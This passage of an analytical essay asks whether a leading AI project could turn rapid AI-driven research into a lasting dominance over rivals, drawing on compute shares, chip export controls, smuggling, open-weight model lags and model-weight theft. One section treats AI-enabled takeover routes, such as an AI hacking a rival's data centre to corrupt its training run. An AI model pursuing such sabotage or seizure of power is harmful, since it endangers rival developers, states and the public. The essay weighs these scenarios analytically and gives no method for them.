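Her notes also include a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote that a small group with better technology usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and normally sells or leases the technology. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, mentions that Hanson raised a similar doubt in his review of Bostrom's book.

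The cost of computing has weakened this objection. Anthropic's recent rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter would have to grow 250-fold to reach the $10 trillion a year that Christiano's figures imply. A project that needs so many chips has to become very large before it can lead. Governments can also find such a project easily, and Christiano thought an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's.

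To make its lead permanent, the leader has to stop its rivals before they catch up, so it has only the days or months of its original lead. *The free world must prevail*, a 2024 essay on the website Situational Awareness, describes turning superintelligence into military dominance through robot factories and mass production. But if fully automated industry doubles every year, as Binder estimated, a three-month lead gives the leader only 19% more factories than a rival that started with the same number. Better designs could matter more than the number of factories, though someone still has to build and test them.

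The leader in Yudkowsky's scenario would instead use molecular technology, which might need no conventional factories. Even so, a week allows only two consecutive orders from a laboratory with a 72-hour turnaround. Twist Bioscience needed almost three weeks to make and test Claude's protein designs. An AI that needed even one such round of tests could not act on the results within the week.

Sabotage would need less manufacturing. An AI could try to break into a rival's data centre and corrupt its training run, and it might succeed within hours. But it would have to keep succeeding while the rival repaired the damage, disconnected its machines or started again elsewhere. Hacking skill also spreads. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, described a test in which GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model, built working attacks on six recent versions of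 the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A state with nuclear weapons could still retaliate after losing all its data centres, unless the leader could disarm it.

The American nuclear monopoly is the obvious precedent for a leader that had years to act. In the discussion under Grace's notes, a reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities as soon as it had a few bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Nobody can settle what would have happened, but the number of bombs and the knowledge of how to make them both mattered, and in the first years factories limited the number.

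A rival that expects to lose everything also has a reason to act early. If a takeoff is visible and lasts for years, other states can steal the technology, form a coalition or threaten force before the leader is out of reach. They would have far less opportunity if it lasted a week.

### How scarcity can protect a lead

The shortages that slow the leader can also keep its rivals from catching up. An idea is useful to everyone who learns it, but only one project can use a given chip at a time. If chips, data or factories limit the speed of research, a rival with fewer of these resources may be unable to compensate with cleverer researchers.

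According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The table uses the formula for research compute and cognitive labour to show how much more labour a rival with a seventh of the leader's chips would need to match the leader's pace. It assumes that the leader has today's amounts of both inputs and that the two inputs have equal weight.

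| r | Labour the rival needs to keep up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 times the leader's |
| −0.2 | 25 times the leader's |
| −0.4 | No amount is enough |

At r = −0.4, a rival with unlimited AI labour would reach only about 80% of the leader's present pace. If both sides had unlimited AI labour, the leader would progress seven times as fast at any negative value of r, because progress would depend only on the number of chips. The values of r that make an intelligence explosion small therefore also make a lead in chips hard to overcome. Better algorithms could let the rival run more experiments on each chip, as Davidson argued, but the leader could use the same algorithms if it found or copied them.

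Scarcity can also preserve a lead near a ceiling. The ratio in the earlier table falls towards 1 only if both projects face the same ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes a limit on intelligence itself from a limit on intelligence per unit of resources. If resources set the limit, a project with seven times the chips has a higher ceiling and can stay ahead for as long as it has more chips.

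Governments already try to create this kind of advantage. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply. He also cited trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At the cost per chip of Amazon's New Carlisle site, including buildings and power, $3 billion would buy the equivalent of about 60,000 H100s, or less than half a percent of world capacity. Smuggling on this scale helps individual companies but falls far short of removing the imbalance.

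Controls of this kind last only until the rival builds its own supply, and they give it a strong reason to do so. That takes much longer than copying an algorithm. Ord estimates that a successor to today's lithography would take decades, which suggests that an advantage in chip-making machines could last about that long at the human pace of research, although advanced AI might shorten it. Companies can also rent chips in other countries, so the number of chips within a country's borders is only a rough guide to what its developers can use.

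Data can give the leader a similar advantage. A company whose systems already work in hospitals and factories can collect records of that work, which a rival cannot produce by reasoning alone. The company with the most customers would then get most of what Toner and colleagues call "last-mile" data.

Automating research might also stop one common way that knowledge leaks to competitors. Human researchers take what they know to new employers, and some start competing companies, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. Trammell noted that AI researchers would presumably not be tempted to do this. If AIs did most of the research, fewer people would understand it well enough to repeat it elsewhere, so competitors would catch up more slowly by imitation. Bostrom likewise considered how AI solutions to the problem of loyalty could help a leader.

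AI systems that do research don't resign, but someone can steal them by copying the model's parameters. The thief then has the entire workforce, which no spy in the Manhattan Project could have taken. Running that workforce still takes chips, so a leader with most of the chips has some protection after a theft.

### Gaps in late 2026

The leading companies are close together on Epoch AI's capability index. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's older Claude Fable 5.1. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 also scored eight points above Fable 5.1, which had come out ten weeks earlier, so a five-point lead is about six weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent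 pace. By the time of Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), later in November, a new OpenAI model had joined Fable 5.2 at the top.

Which model leads also depends on the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee used the index's earlier scoring method, which put Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software engineering. For a company trying to automate AI research, a lead in software engineering may be more useful than an overall lead.

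Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score. By this measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Barry found a longer delay in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Tom's Hardware reported an estimate by Mozilla in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

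| Comparison with leading proprietary models | Delay |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Chinese open-weight models (Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware) | 4 months |
| Best open-weight model in cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months |

China has a smaller share of computing power, but its best open-weight model is no more than about three months behind the public frontier. That model is also about three months ahead of Amazon's, although Amazon runs one of the largest data centres in the world. Chips evidently weren't decisive here, but followers in 2026 may need fewer experiments than the leaders did because they can learn from published papers and study the leaders' public models.

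Comparisons over several years are less certain. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warned against measuring every generation of models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was made. Raschka's examples since 2024 were 64 to 175 days behind when released. If the delay in days has stayed about the same while progress has sped up, the gap in capability has grown, as in the arithmetic of the three-month lead.

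These figures also describe only models that outsiders can test. Raschka noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and there are signs that they hold some back. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic reserved a version of the new model without the same safeguards, called Mythos, for vetted groups. Three days before that release, news came of a proof of a 2008 quantum-computing conjecture. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that the research system behind the proof ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and found it by the third day. Neither report shows how far Anthropic's strongest private model is ahead of OpenAI's or Google's, which is the comparison that would matter in a race.

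Even complete figures for private models would describe a period in which people still direct the research. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Full automation could change both the leader's pace and the speed of imitation. A company might stop releasing its best models, leaving followers less to copy, and its AI researchers might keep its methods secret. But followers would have their own automated researchers a few months later, and might then rediscover those methods quickly.

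Today's 93-day delay could therefore equal either ten months or almost 13 years of progress at today's pace, depending on how much full automation speeds up research. Even if it equaled almost 13 years, the follower could reach the same point 93 days later if it had enough chips and the leader did nothing to stop it.
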